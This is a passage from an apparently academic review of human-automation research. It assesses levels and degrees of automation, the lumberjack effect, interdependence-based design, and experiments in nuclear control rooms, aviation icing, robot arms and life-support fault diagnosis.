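They also doubt the finding on situation awareness. Operators rated how important various process parameters were, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A more automated procedure might even raise the score by drawing attention to the parameters that matter, while the operator keeps less track of their current values.

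Another problem is that the experiment had only eight crews. If each crew has one score per condition, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences. The delay that Griffiths and colleagues found among 204 students was less than half a standard deviation. An experiment with eight crews could easily miss an effect of roughly that size.

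The 2018 table and the 2020 article also seem inconsistent. The table has a 0 for routine performance, but Wickens and colleagues quote a statement in the article that the experiment did not measure it. This is probably because Jamieson and Skraaning first classified handling the valve as routine performance and later as failure performance. The earlier label fits the lumberjack model better because the aid was working. Under that label, the experiment found no detectable benefit in routine work and did not test recovery.

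In their own ratings, however, the operators reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) label this result as support for the lumberjack model in a slide presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Wickens and colleagues argue that it deserved more weight. Ratings are usually weaker evidence than performance, but experienced operators may notice a risk that does not show up in the scores of eight crews. In their rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer each criticism and keep their sceptical conclusion.

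The slides include an earlier nuclear experiment that is not in the 2018 article. More automated procedures made routine work more efficient (p < .014) but had no detectable effect on failure performance, workload or situation awareness. This supports the benefit that the lumberjack model predicts but not the drawback. The experiment is weak evidence about experts, though. One slide describes the participants as licensed operators, but another lists most of them as engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the aid.

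In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help if a system failed. Researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. Process specialists judged 127 possible episodes harmless and examined the other 17 more closely. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. The result is encouraging for highly automated plants, but the study did not compare this system with a less automated one, so it cannot show what difference the degree of automation made.

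None of these experiments refutes the lumberjack effect, but together with the older ones they show how little support it has outside the laboratory. A designer of a nuclear control room cannot assume that a correlation found among students will hold for licensed crews.

### Too few facts or the wrong concepts

Kaber proposes to fix poor predictions by collecting more data for more detailed levels. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone will ever collect enough. They quote the researcher Harold Price, who warned in 1985 that methods for function allocation depended on a large stock of data on human performance, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. He wrote that such data did not exist and probably never would. For example, a control room with new displays, procedures and staffing would need new measurements, and the designers would finish before researchers had made them.

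In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan suggested that function allocation had reached a dead end because faulty concepts kept researchers from putting their facts in order. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect the same may be true of levels. In their slides, they describe trying to grade the automation in six nuclear scenarios from a 1998 experiment and finding that they could justify almost any classification by changing the formula.

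Jamieson and Skraaning would rather build prototypes, test them in realistic work and draw design principles from the results. In one project on highly automated nuclear plants, designers had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with a single agent representing them all. They also had to decide whether one operator should talk to the automation or the whole crew should hear the conversation. Research on levels gave the designers no useful guidance, and it is hard to see how it could have, since two control rooms with identical automation profiles could differ on both questions.

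They also warn that, although teamwork and trust probably matter, replacing levels with a theory built on either one alone would narrow designers' options just as levels have.

### How automation changes the work

Dekker and Woods object to treating a machine as a substitute for a person. If automating one task transforms the rest of the job, a measure of how much of that task the machine does will miss most of the change, even with perfect data.

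In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) develop the argument with an accident at sea, reconstructed from the crew's point of view. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The ship's satellite receiver had lost the signal from its antenna and begun to estimate the position from speed and heading. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than a day, while wind and current pushed the ship sideways.

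Satellite navigation had changed the officers' job from working out the ship's position to judging whether the receiver's position was trustworthy. Comparing that position with the planned route could not reveal the error, because the autopilot was using the same wrong position to stay on the route. The autopilot's level of automation stayed the same when the receiver lost its signal, but the information it was using became less reliable. The main sign of this on the receiver was a small abbreviation.

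Supporters of the degree of automation can also explain this accident. The crew relied on highly automated navigation that had worked well, and responded badly when it failed, as the lumberjack effect predicts. But the two explanations lead to different remedies. If the degree of automation was the problem, officers should do more of the navigating themselves. If coordination was the problem, the ship can keep its autopilot, provided that the officers cannot miss the change from measured to estimated positions. The accident alone does not show which remedy would work better.

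Woods and Nadine Sarter offer a similar diagnosis of aviation in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They suggest that the cockpit problems people tend to blame on too much automation or on human error may be breakdowns in coordination between the pilots and the machine.

The objection to substitution is stronger against the Fitts list than against the four-stage model. Parasuraman and his colleagues told designers to check how a proposed level would affect workload, awareness and skill, so they did not assume that the person's work would stay the same. But they still start with an allocation and treat the changes in the work as side effects. Dekker and Woods would start with coordination instead.

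### The Defense Science Board's advice

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, took a similar position in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The board uses "autonomy" to mean any capability that people delegate to a machine, and it stresses that people supervise every such system to some degree. Its task force reviewed many studies of levels that the Department of Defense had funded, and recommended that the department stop using levels.

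The Defense Science Board task force objected mainly to using levels as a roadmap, in which engineers treat each higher level as the next milestone. Such a programme might give a drone automatic route planning because the next level requires it, but neglect a display showing the operator whether the drone is still pursuing the right goal. The task force said these programmes produce brittle designs, which work in expected conditions but need extra staff to cope with anything else.

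Its figures show how large the hidden human work can be. Planners had expected drones to fly about 20 continuous patrols, but commanders came to want 85. Although the drones had no pilots on board, it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. The example shows that a vehicle's high level of automation is a poor guide to how much work remains for people. It does not show that levels caused the problem, which the task force attributes to demands that exceeded what the system was designed for.

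The task force proposed replacing levels with three ways of looking at each design. Designers should consider what the automation does for people of different ranks, from the drone's operator to the mission commander. They should plan how the division of work will change between take-off, the mission and landing. They should also openly weigh five trade-offs, such as the one between performing best in expected conditions and coping with surprises.

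The task force rejected a single level for a whole vehicle and mission, but its framework still asks for an "explicit allocation of cognitive functions" between human and computer, so the proposal is less radical than it sounds. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to using levels as development targets. A researcher who uses levels only to rank the conditions in an experiment could accept nearly all of it.

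### Planning a robot's footsteps

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, propose a more specific alternative, in which designers start from interdependence, the ways each party needs or could benefit from the other's help. The designer then has to provide three things. Observability means each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state and view of the situation. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does, whether by an order, a warning or a suggestion.

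Their example is a walking robot that has to plan its footsteps. Suppose the robot must cross a pile of rubble while its operator watches through a camera from another building. Using the ten-level scale, a designer would see choices such as these:

- At level 1, the operator places every footstep.
- At level 4, the robot suggests a complete set of footsteps, which the operator can use or ignore.
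- At level 5, the robot suggests the footsteps and walks if the operator approves.
- At level 6, it walks unless the operator objects in time.
- At level 7, it walks and then reports what it did.

The designer might choose level 5 because the robot plans quickly but sometimes makes mistakes, and a fall would be expensive. This is sensible but leaves most of the interface undecided. One version of level 5 shows the message "Path found. Proceed?" and two buttons. Another draws every planned footprint on a 3D picture of the rubble. The operator has the same authority in both, but only the second lets them notice that a footprint is on a loose board.

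In an interdependence analysis, the designer divides the task into parts and asks how well one party could do each part alone. The answer may be that it can do the whole part reliably, that it can do it but not reliably, that it can only contribute, or that it cannot do it at all. The designer then asks whether the other party could help, and whether that help is necessary or would just make the work faster or more reliable. For the rubble, the analysis might look like this:

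| Part of the task | The robot alone | The operator's help | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the shape of the ground | Can do it, but not reliably | Would make it more reliable | A view of the robot's map beside the camera picture |
| Recognise loose or slippery surfaces | Cannot do it | Necessary | A way to mark places where the robot must not step |
| Choose the footsteps | Can do it, but not reliably | Would make it more reliable | A preview of each footprint, and a way to move one |
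| Keep its balance while walking | Can do it reliably | Too slow to be useful | A clear signal if the robot slips or stops |

These entries are illustrative, and a team with a better robot would fill in the table differently. The last column lists the interface requirements. The map and the slip signal provide observability, the preview provides predictability, and the tools for marking the ground and moving a footprint provide directability.

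The designer then repeats the analysis with the roles reversed. An operator can also choose the footsteps, but may not know how far the robot's leg can reach. The robot can check each footstep the operator moves and show which ones it cannot reach. It might also adjust the next few steps to fit. The operator and the robot can then correct each other's mistakes in a single plan.

The finished interface would still be at level 5, since the robot waits for approval before it walks. But a designer could not infer from the level that the interface needs the preview or the tool for moving a footprint. Without them, an operator who dislikes one step out of 12 has to reject the whole plan or take over by hand. Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy comes closer, because it has an entry for options that a person and a computer generate together, but it does not specify what each of them must see to do this.

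Interdependence analysis also has drawbacks. Four rows are enough for an illustration, but a real task might need hundreds, and two designers could disagree about how reliable the robot is in many of them. The analysis produces a long list of requirements, which can't easily be used to rank one design against another. It doesn't directly tell a manager which of two prototypes will leave operators less able to recover.

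### Does coordination produce better designs?

The most impressive practical evidence comes from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest in which operators remotely guided robots through disaster-response tasks. Johnson's team, which designed its interface around interdependence, won the simulation round in 2013 and came second with a real robot in the 2015 final. These results show that the approach can produce a very good system under pressure, but not that it caused the team's success, because the teams also differed in their engineers, software and robots. The robot that won in 2015, for example, could kneel and roll on wheels, which made it much less likely to fall.

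Wickens, who defends the degree of automation, also provides support for this case. In the 2021 talk on NASA's website, he says that transparency can reduce the problems that highly automated systems cause when they fail. Transparency is close to what Johnson and his colleagues call observability. Wickens treats it as a way to reduce the effect of a high degree of automation, while Johnson and his colleagues treat it as part of what a designer must decide from the start. An experiment could test these views by varying both transparency and the degree of automation. If transparent displays removed the difference in how well operators recover from failures at low and high degrees of automation, the degree would matter much less to designers. If a large difference remained, designers would have to consider the degree however well the machine coordinated with its operator.

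Coordination, too, has not yet met the standard that Jamieson and Skraaning apply to levels. The reasoning is persuasive and the footstep example is useful, but the method's inventors chose that example, so it is a weak test. The approach does allow some predictions. If the table for the rubble is right, taking away the tool for marking loose surfaces should lead to more falls on loose surfaces but make little difference on solid ground. Researchers could check this by removing one form of support at a time.

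Comparing the two design methods would be harder but more informative. Teams could receive the same robot, budget and deadline, with half designing by levels and half by interdependence. Operators who had worked with neither group would then use the resulting systems, first in normal conditions and then with faults the designers had not known about. The comparison would need many teams, because with only a few, differences in the designers' skill could hide any effect of the method.

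## Do the levels form an ordered scale?

Jamieson and Skraaning had to rank their versions of the nuclear procedure system from least to most automated before they could test whether operators did worse with the most automated one. Critics of the degree of automation therefore need a ranking as much as its defenders do, at least when they test it.

A ranking of this kind is an ordinal scale, which has to meet two conditions. First, any two items must be comparable, even if the result is a tie. Second, the comparisons must be consistent, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Exam grades meet both conditions. Rock, paper, scissors fails the second, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Boxes ranked by which fits inside which meet the second condition but fail the first, because with a tall, narrow box and a short, wide one, neither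 may fit inside the other. Mathematicians call this arrangement a partial order.

### One list with several kinds of step

Suppose a bank's computer watches card payments for fraud, and an analyst decides how to respond to a suspicious one. The bank could, for example, block the card, refuse the payment, phone the customer or do nothing. On the ten-level list, levels 2 to 4 differ in how many responses the analyst sees, levels 5 and 6 differ in how the analyst consents, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports to the analyst.

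The levels may not be steps on one dimension. A level 3 computer shows three responses and hides the rest, while a level 4 computer recommends one that the analyst can ignore. If the analyst can still open the full menu, level 4 leaves more choice than level 3.

Johnson and colleagues raise a related problem about getting options, which seems a lesser task than selecting one. If the computer filters the options and the analyst has no other way to find them, the computer may have made most of the choice before the analyst sees the list. They also ask whether starting an action matters more than telling someone about it, and answer that this probably depends on the action and the information. Refusing a £4 payment for a sandwich without asking matters less than failing to mention that 300 cards were blocked overnight.

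On one reading, levels 7 to 9 are in reverse order, because a computer at level 7 always produces a report and so does slightly more work than one at level 9. Level 9 is higher only in the sense that the computer controls whether the analyst hears anything. An analyst at level 9 might still hear more than one at level 8, if the level 9 computer reports every blocked card and the level 8 analyst never thinks to ask.

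Still, nearly every step takes something away from the person. The analyst first stops thinking up the responses, then no longer sees all of them, then no longer compares them. Later steps remove the need for the analyst's approval, the chance to object, the automatic report and finally the right to any report. Read this way, the levels are in a sensible order. In *A Continuous and Quantitative Metric for the Levels of Automation*, Braun, Flad and Hohmann also judged that the levels were in a consistent order of increasing automation in all 14 taxonomies they assessed, including the 1978 one, though they did not argue the point level by level.

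But ordering levels by what they take away ranks only systems that take those things away in the same sequence. A fraud system might offer three responses, wait for approval, and afterwards report what it did only if the analyst asks. It has features of levels 3, 5 and 8. The ten levels cover only one sequence of combinations of several dimensions, and this system's combination is not among them. Johnson and colleagues conclude that thinking in terms of several task-specific dimensions is more productive than thinking in terms of a single scale.

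### Nine systems and 36 pairs

The degree of automation starts from profiles, so it treats automation as having several dimensions. To see how many profiles it can put in order, suppose the bank can automate two stages, each at three levels.

| Level | Assessing the payment | Responding to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The analyst does it | The analyst does it |
| 1 | The computer flags unusual payments, and the analyst judges them | The computer offers a few responses, and the analyst chooses |
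| 2 | The computer judges every payment | The computer chooses a response and carries it out |

A system that judges every payment and leaves the response to the analyst has the profile 2–0. There are nine such profiles, which form 36 pairs.

The safest way to rank the systems is by dominance, where one system outranks another if its level is higher at one stage and no lower at the other. System 2–1 therefore outranks 1–1. This rule ranks 27 of the 36 pairs. In the other nine, each system has the higher level at one stage.

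The postulate that a later stage counts as more automation helps with some of these. If the same level moves from assessing to responding, and the other stage is manual in each case, the second system ranks higher. That puts 0–1 above 1–0, and 0–2 above 2–0. Consistency then gives two more results. Since 0–2 is above 0–1, it must also be above 1–0, and since 1–2 is above 0–2, it must also be above 2–0. Five pairs remain unranked:

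- 2–0 and 0–1: a computer that judges every payment, or one that only offers responses.
- 2–0 and 1–1: full assessment alone, or a little help at both stages.
- 1–1 and 0–2: a little help at both stages, or full control of the response alone.
- 2–1 and 0–2: full assessment with some suggested responses, or full control of the response alone.
- 2–1 and 1–2: full automation of one stage and partial automation of the other, in either arrangement.

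A looser reading of the postulate would put 1–2 above 2–1, because the two systems only swap levels. The ranking of the other four pairs depends on how far apart the levels are, as well as on how much more a later stage counts. With one point for level 1, two for level 2 and a weight of 1.5 for responding, 2–0 scores 2 and 1–1 scores 2.5. But judging every payment may be far harder than flagging a few. If level 2 is worth three points, 2–0 scores 3 and ranks above 1–1.

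Designs that mix levels are the hardest to rank, but they may also be the most realistic. In *Designing by Degree*, a conference paper on an uncrewed naval vessel, experts assessed three ways of delegating work to the vessel. Two each kept a single level across all stages of the decision cycle, while the third used different levels at different stages. The experts thought the mixed design best reflected operational, regulatory and technological realities.

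With more stages, level-by-level comparison leaves more pairs of systems unranked. A stage with *k* levels allows *k*(*k* + 1)/2 combinations in which the first system is no higher than the second. Multiplying these numbers across the stages and subtracting the cases where both systems are identical gives the number of pairs that can be ranked. For two stages with three levels each, that is 6 × 6 − 9 = 27.

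| Taxonomy | Profiles | Pairs | Ranked level by level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, three levels each | 9 | 36 | 27 (75%) |
| Four stages, three levels each | 81 | 3,240 | 1,215 (37.5%) |
| Four stages with SESAR's levels | 2,268 | 2,570,778 | 553,392 (22%) |

The last row uses the European air traffic taxonomy, which has 6, 6, 7 and 9 levels, counting level 0. The later-stage postulate would rank some of the remaining pairs, and the number depends on how broadly one reads it. The percentages are also calculated as if all profiles were equally likely, although some make no practical sense. Still, they show that adding levels to a taxonomy can make it worse at ranking systems. Each new level allows a more exact description, but it also creates more ways for one system to be ahead of another at one stage and behind it at a different stage.

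### When are two levels the same?

Moving "the same level" to a later stage assumes that a level at one stage has an equivalent at another. In the bank example, flagging unusual payments and offering a few responses seem equivalent only because the table gives them the same number.

Levels are hard to compare across stages in the SESAR taxonomy from *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, because the stages have different numbers of levels. For example, three reasonable ways of comparing level 3 for acquiring information with level 5 for carrying out actions give different answers. The action level is higher by number, but the two are almost equal as fractions of the way to full automation (3/5 and 5/8). The acquisition level is higher by name, because the taxonomy calls it "medium-level" automation and the action level "low-level".

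Converting levels to fractions is not neutral, because the fraction depends on how finely someone has divided the stage. If SESAR's researchers split one of the acquisition levels above level 3 in two, level 3 would fall from 3/5 to 3/6 of the way up, even though the equipment was the same.

Only the ends of the scales clearly match, since "the person does all of it" and "the machine does all of it" mean much the same at every stage. In the small example, if level 2 is full automation at both stages, the postulate can still place 0–2 above 2–0, and two of the other rankings follow. Only 0–1 and 1–0 can no longer be ranked against each other. But in real systems, most of the interesting levels are in the middle.

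Matching the ends of the scales still does not show that the later stage should rank higher. One computer might judge millions of payments and leave the analyst to decide what to do about the bad ones. Another might pick a response after the analyst has judged every payment by hand. The first seems to do far more work, but the second ranks higher under the postulate. This ranking makes better sense if "more automation" means a greater risk to the person's skill in choosing and acting. But researchers want to find out whether automating later stages carries that greater risk, so they cannot also make it part of the definition.

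### Do experimenters need the missing comparisons?

The main defence, from Wickens and his co-authors, is that none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis required comparing profiles that dominance leaves unranked. In a typical experiment, the bank might test a detector, then the same detector with suggested responses, then a version that also blocks cards. The order of these profiles, 2–0, 2–1 and 2–2, is undisputed because only the level at the second stage changes, so no level at one stage has to be matched with a level at another.

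This is a good defence of ranking such conditions, but the report about the 18 experiments is weaker evidence than it seems. The meta-analysis included only studies that compared at least two degrees of automation, as its own postulates define them, so an experiment that compared only 2–0 with 1–1 would not have qualified. The absence of such experiments reflects the selection rule and what experimenters like to build, and is not evidence about the systems that banks and airlines buy.

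One of the 18, Endsley and Kaber's 1999 test of their ten levels, seems to contain the comparison after all. From level 3 to level 4, the computer does more of the generating but less of the implementing, the pattern that the postulates leave unranked. There is a similar trade-off between generating and selecting when level 7 is compared with levels 6 and 8. These are only three of the 45 pairs of levels, too few to have changed the meta-analysis much. But they mean that dominance does not support the whole of Endsley and Kaber's sequence from 1 to 10.

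The ordering is therefore sound for a series of systems in which each does everything the previous one does and more. It cannot always rank two systems that different engineers designed for different purposes.

### Putting a number on automation

A numerical score would make every pair of systems comparable. If one system is ahead at some stage and behind at none, it gets the higher total whatever positive weights the stages are given. For the other pairs, the order depends on the weights, so the score's usefulness depends on whether there is a good basis for choosing them.

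Wei, Macwan and Wieringa (1998), in *A quantitative measure for degree of automation*, made the best-known attempt. They divide the work into tasks, give each task a weight, and calculate the automated share:

degree of automation = total weight of automated tasks / total weight of all tasks

The result runs from 0, when people do everything, to 1, when machines do everything. In *Toward an objective measure of automation for the electric grid*, Haass, Warrender and colleagues (2015) explain that the weights can reflect a task's effect on the system's performance, the mainly physical demands it places on people, or the mental load that people perceive. Weights from different sources can rank the same two systems differently. Suppose the bank's tasks have the following weights.

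| Task | Effect on performance | Mental load |
|---|---|---|
| Screening payments | 6 | 2 |
| Choosing a response | 3 | 5 |
| Writing to the customer | 1 | 3 |

A system that automates only the screening scores 0.6 by effect on performance and 0.2 by mental load, while one that automates only the choice of response scores 0.3 and 0.5 on the same measures. The first system is therefore more automated by effect on performance, and the second by mental load.

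The formula also treats every task as either automated or manual. If the computer recommends a response and the analyst has to approve it, someone must still score the task as 0 or 1, which loses the distinctions the levels were meant to capture. Splitting the task into smaller ones would recover some of those distinctions, but each part would need its own weight. Braun and colleagues add that the method applies only to work that divides into discrete tasks, which excludes a driver and a computer steering together.

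Wei and Wieringa apply the measure to a simulated system in *Transition Behavior of Mental Load and Performance When Automation Level Changes*. The system had 12 linked units, or cells, each of which could be manual or automatic. Six students had to bring cells to requested values and hold the others steady. Because cells carry different loads, the degree of automation depends on which cells are automated as well as how many. TU Delft's course slides, *Cyber Ergonomics Degree of Automation*, therefore plot separate curves for taking manual control of cells 1 to 6 and cells 7 to 12.

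The degree of automation in the experiment ranged from 0 to 0.85. Wei and Wieringa fitted two equations to five of these settings, where *D* is the degree of automation:

mental load = 88.11 − 48.99*D*

performance = 6.67 + 6.4*D* − 4.51*D*²

Designers would like to have equations like these. The second one predicts that performance peaks when *D* is about 0.71 and then falls slightly. But the data support it less well than its near-perfect fit (R² = .99) suggests. Four of the five settings were between 0.53 and 0.85, and performance was about 8.8 or 8.9 out of 10 at all of them. The fifth, at 0.17, scored 7.6. A curve with three adjustable numbers will almost inevitably fit such points closely, and they cannot show where the peak is.

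The figures for mental load (R² = .57) cast doubt on the distances between levels. The students' average rating fell by only 3.5 points between 0.17 and 0.67, half the length of the scale, but by 21 points between 0.67 and 0.70. Practice may explain part of this, because the students did the sessions in a fixed order. Even so, if equal steps on the scale are supposed to mean equal amounts of automation, they did not reduce the students' mental load by anything like equal amounts.

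The score also risks being circular. If the weights measure how much load each task imposes, a finding that a higher degree of automation reduces load is partly built into the score. Wei and Wieringa limit this problem by weighting tasks by the demands they impose and then asking the students how much load they felt, because the demands and the felt load need not agree.

The measure is not widely used. Haass and colleagues surveyed the work that cited it and found a few values for simulations but none for a system in service. They attribute this to the effort of determining a weight for every task.

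Their own alternative avoids weights by counting actions in the logs of an electricity control room. The level of automation at any moment is the share of recent actions that machines performed:

level of automation = machine actions / all actions

They tried this on 31 days of records from a utility in the north-eastern United States, using a moving ten-minute window. For several days the grid ran at a high level of automation. When a snowstorm hit on the ninth day, the level began to swing between low and high as automatic devices isolated faults and operators worked to restore power.

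This is a quick way to see when people are stepping in, but it doesn't measure how the system divides the work. Alarms count as machine actions, so a burst of them can raise the level just when operators are busiest. In one power cut, operators began switching circuits remotely, which registered as fully manual work. The new arrangement of the grid then set off alarms, and the level rose to fully automated. The logs also had no usable record of who made decisions, so the measure missed the decision stage, which matters most in the dispute over the critical boundary.

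Braun and colleagues instead measure how far automation narrows what a person can easily do:

level of automation = 1 − (options with automation / options under manual control)

"Options" here is a calculated quantity that accounts for the effort each action requires. In their example, a car approaches a stationary one from 150 metres away. The accelerator becomes harder to press, then the car brakes gently in a way the driver can overrule, and finally it makes an emergency stop. The first version of the system averages 0.56 over the approach. Doubling the pedal's resistance raises this only to 0.57, but doubling it and starting it 30 metres earlier raises the average to 0.64. This measure handles shared control, which the ten levels and Wei's formula do not. The order of the three versions is also convincing, though the numbers depend on the starting distance. Starting 300 metres away would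 halve all of them, because none of the versions acts that early.

Their measure deliberately covers only automation that narrows the person's choice of action. A report after the event does not change what the person could have done, so levels 7, 8 and 9 of the 1978 list would tie, even though Braun and colleagues accept the order of that list. The bank's detector, which judges every payment but leaves the analyst free to respond, would score 0 and rank below a simple menu that steers the analyst towards a few responses. Wei's formula would rank the detector first if the bank weighted tasks by their effect on performance, and would give the menu a score of 0 if the menu counted as manual work.

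## What experiments change when they raise the degree of automation

Even when everyone agrees which of two systems is more automated, the ranking does not explain why people work differently with them. Designers need to know why in order to choose a remedy. If people recover badly from a failure because they are out of practice, their employer can schedule drills. If the cause is a screen that no longer shows the raw readings, a better screen may help a lot more than drills, which will do little. Experiments could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, but most experimenters instead build a more capable aid, which changes several things at once.

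### Adding advice or swapping it in

In one of the earliest comparisons, published in 1990, Crocoll and Coury had participants identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. As Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens describe the experiment, one group's aid identified each target, another's recommended whether to engage it, and a third group's did both. The aids' mistakes hurt performance more when people had a recommendation to follow than when they were given only the target's identity and decided for themselves.

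The group with both kinds of help received the same information as the identity group, plus a recommendation. The group with only a recommendation also had automation at a later stage, but its aid did not identify the target. If that group does badly when the aid is wrong, either the recommendation or the missing information could be the cause.

Most researchers keep the earlier stage of automation when they add a later one, so the stage and the number of aids rise together. If the larger system produces a poor result, researchers cannot tell whether the cause is that advice is riskier than information or that any second aid would have given people one more thing to rely on.

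It can be unclear which of these changes an experiment made. In Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 study of ice on aircraft, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, some pilots had a "status" display and others a "command" display. According to Manzey and colleagues, the command display gave the icing condition and recommended a response. But Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), the team developing the icing system, write that the status pilots received the location of the ice and the command pilots received the appropriate response. On that description, the command display added advice but left out the location of the ice.

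The experiment was unusually realistic. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking ice can cause. Nine pilots used one display, nine used the other, and nine had neither. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight, and nowhere in the other four. The displays were right 70% of the time.

In the figures that Bragg and colleagues give for stalls, pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. The rate was 18% when an aid was right and 89% when it was wrong. An aid with 70% reliability would therefore produce more stalls than no aid at all:

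0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% ≈ 39%

By the same arithmetic, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even. This assumes that pilots would respond to a wrong message the same way however rare wrong messages were. They might well check a more reliable aid less, which would raise the break-even point. A fair comparison of two stages therefore has to keep reliability the same, because otherwise the less reliable aid may look worse whatever its stage.

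Wrong information did more harm with the command display, and it was also particularly harmful when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where a pilot may have to respond immediately, even if the response is sometimes wrong. The better stage to automate may therefore depend on how much time the pilot has.

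### What counts as a failure

When a status display wrongly places the ice on the tailplane, the pilot still has to choose a response, and may notice while doing so that the shaking suggests the wings. A pilot can follow a wrong command without that step. But the difference can be small, because a pilot who reasons correctly from the wrong location will still do the wrong thing, since the recovery from a tailplane stall is nearly the reverse of the recovery from a wing stall.

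The differences grow when the computer also acts. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 people act as payload specialists steering a simulated robot arm in space. They varied the stage of automation for choosing camera views and for controlling the arm's path. An early-stage aid for the path can display how far the arm has strayed, while a late-stage one steers the arm itself. Each later stage improved performance and reduced workload while the automation was reliable, but the consequences were severe when it failed.

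Sebok, Wickens and Gacy (2011), in *Automation for Human-Robotic Interaction*, describe several ways in which such automation can fail. It can fail to warn of a hazard, raise a false alarm, recommend a riskier course than the operator's current one, or select a wrong path and move the arm along it. Each failure requires a different response from the operator, who must spot the hazard without a warning, dismiss the false alarm, reject the advice, or stop the arm.

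Operators may also have different amounts of time to correct an error. With a misleading display, the arm goes off course only as fast as the operator moves it, while an autopilot that has picked the wrong path starts towards the obstacle at once. If operators rescue the arm less often with the autopilot, they may have lost track of the arm, or they may have had less time and more to undo.

In some of Li and colleagues' scenarios, the path control kept working and a separate hazard-avoidance system failed, which avoids part of this problem. If that system fails in the same way for everyone, any difference in how people cope must come from the rest of the automation. Collisions after this failure are therefore better evidence about the effect of stage than collisions after the path control fails.

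The robot-arm team, Sebok and colleagues, treated failures as a separate variable. In their software for predicting operators' performance, the user sets how reliable the automation is and how it fails separately from what it does. In *MIDAS-FAST*, a later poster, Sebok, Wickens and colleagues also list the degree of automation and the type of failure as separate influences on operators. Studies that pool experiments usually cannot separate the two influences, because each experimenter has chosen one or two failures that suit the system. In Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear experiment, for example, a valve in the plant failed but the aid did not.

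### Practice, attention and time

The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows that many other things can change even when one laboratory builds all the aids for the same task. The 56 engineering students worked in four groups of 14, three with aids and one without. Each student dealt with six faults in each of five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups had their aids in the middle three. At the end of the fourth block, the aids gave a wrong diagnosis for one extra fault.

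| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Diagnosis, list and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time with oxygen out of range | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The first row is surprising, because all three aids gave the same diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues conclude that students with the most automated aid accepted the diagnosis sooner and checked it less. These students did check less on the most complex faults, where a full check meant trying out control actions as well as reading gauges. But their shorter times may not mean that they accepted the diagnosis sooner, because the clock ran until the student sent the correct repair order. Students with the two simpler aids had to pick that order from a menu, while those with the most automated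 aid only had to confirm it, so some of the seven-second difference may be time spent using the menu.

The result in the second row is almost inevitable, since only the most automated aid helped to control the oxygen. Students with that aid also got less practice at manual control. During the 18 faults that the aids diagnosed correctly, they never stabilised the system by hand, while students with the simpler aids did so every time. When the students returned to manual work in the last block, the two groups with simpler aids kept the oxygen in range better than they had in the first block, and the third group did slightly worse than it had.

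The 2014 meta-analysis counts this result as poor return-to-manual performance. Automation may have eroded a skill, or two groups may have had 18 more chances to learn it. The students had met the task only a day earlier, so they still had plenty to learn. Licensed operators would gain less from 18 extra faults, but might lose more over months without practice. The effect was also weak, and Manzey and colleagues tested it by combining the two simpler aids into one group.

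Diagnosis followed a different pattern, which favours the explanation from practice. Although all three aids diagnosed the faults, students identified faults faster by hand in the last block than in the first. They had kept opening more than 90% of the readings needed to check the aid, so they were still practising diagnosis.

Automation also changes what people do with their spare attention. The students had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute, and those with the most automated aid got better at this as soon as they received it, while the others improved more slowly. A group that spends its free time on a second task may know less about the first when the automation fails than a group that has nothing else to do and can keep watching.

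Kaber, Onal and Endsley's telerobot experiment of 2000 had no second task, so people could have given the robot any attention that automation freed. But both their situation awareness (τ = −.63 in the meta-analysis) and their workload (−.78) fell as automation increased. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment with moving boxes also had no second task, and awareness rose with more automation (+.60). Spare attention alone does not explain these results, although competition from a second task could still explain some other results.

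The time allowed for checking can also change with the degree of automation. Lorenz and colleagues used essentially the same life-support task in 2002, but their most automated aid carried out its plan unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. According to Manzey and colleagues, people with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses and did better when it broke down completely. The lumberjack effect predicts the opposite. This may be because the countdown gave people time to check and no way to finish sooner, while those with the simpler aid had to hurry. Strong practice effects also make the comparison harder to interpret.

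The same aid can produce different results depending on whether people have seen it fail. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated aid, and half of them saw it make a mistake at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The three aids in the first experiment did not differ significantly on this measure. A comparison of two degrees of automation is therefore hard to interpret if one group has already learned to distrust its aid.

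### When a mistake counts as lost awareness

The 2014 meta-analysis counted mistakes such as following wrong advice as lost situation awareness, which makes its result for awareness hard to interpret.

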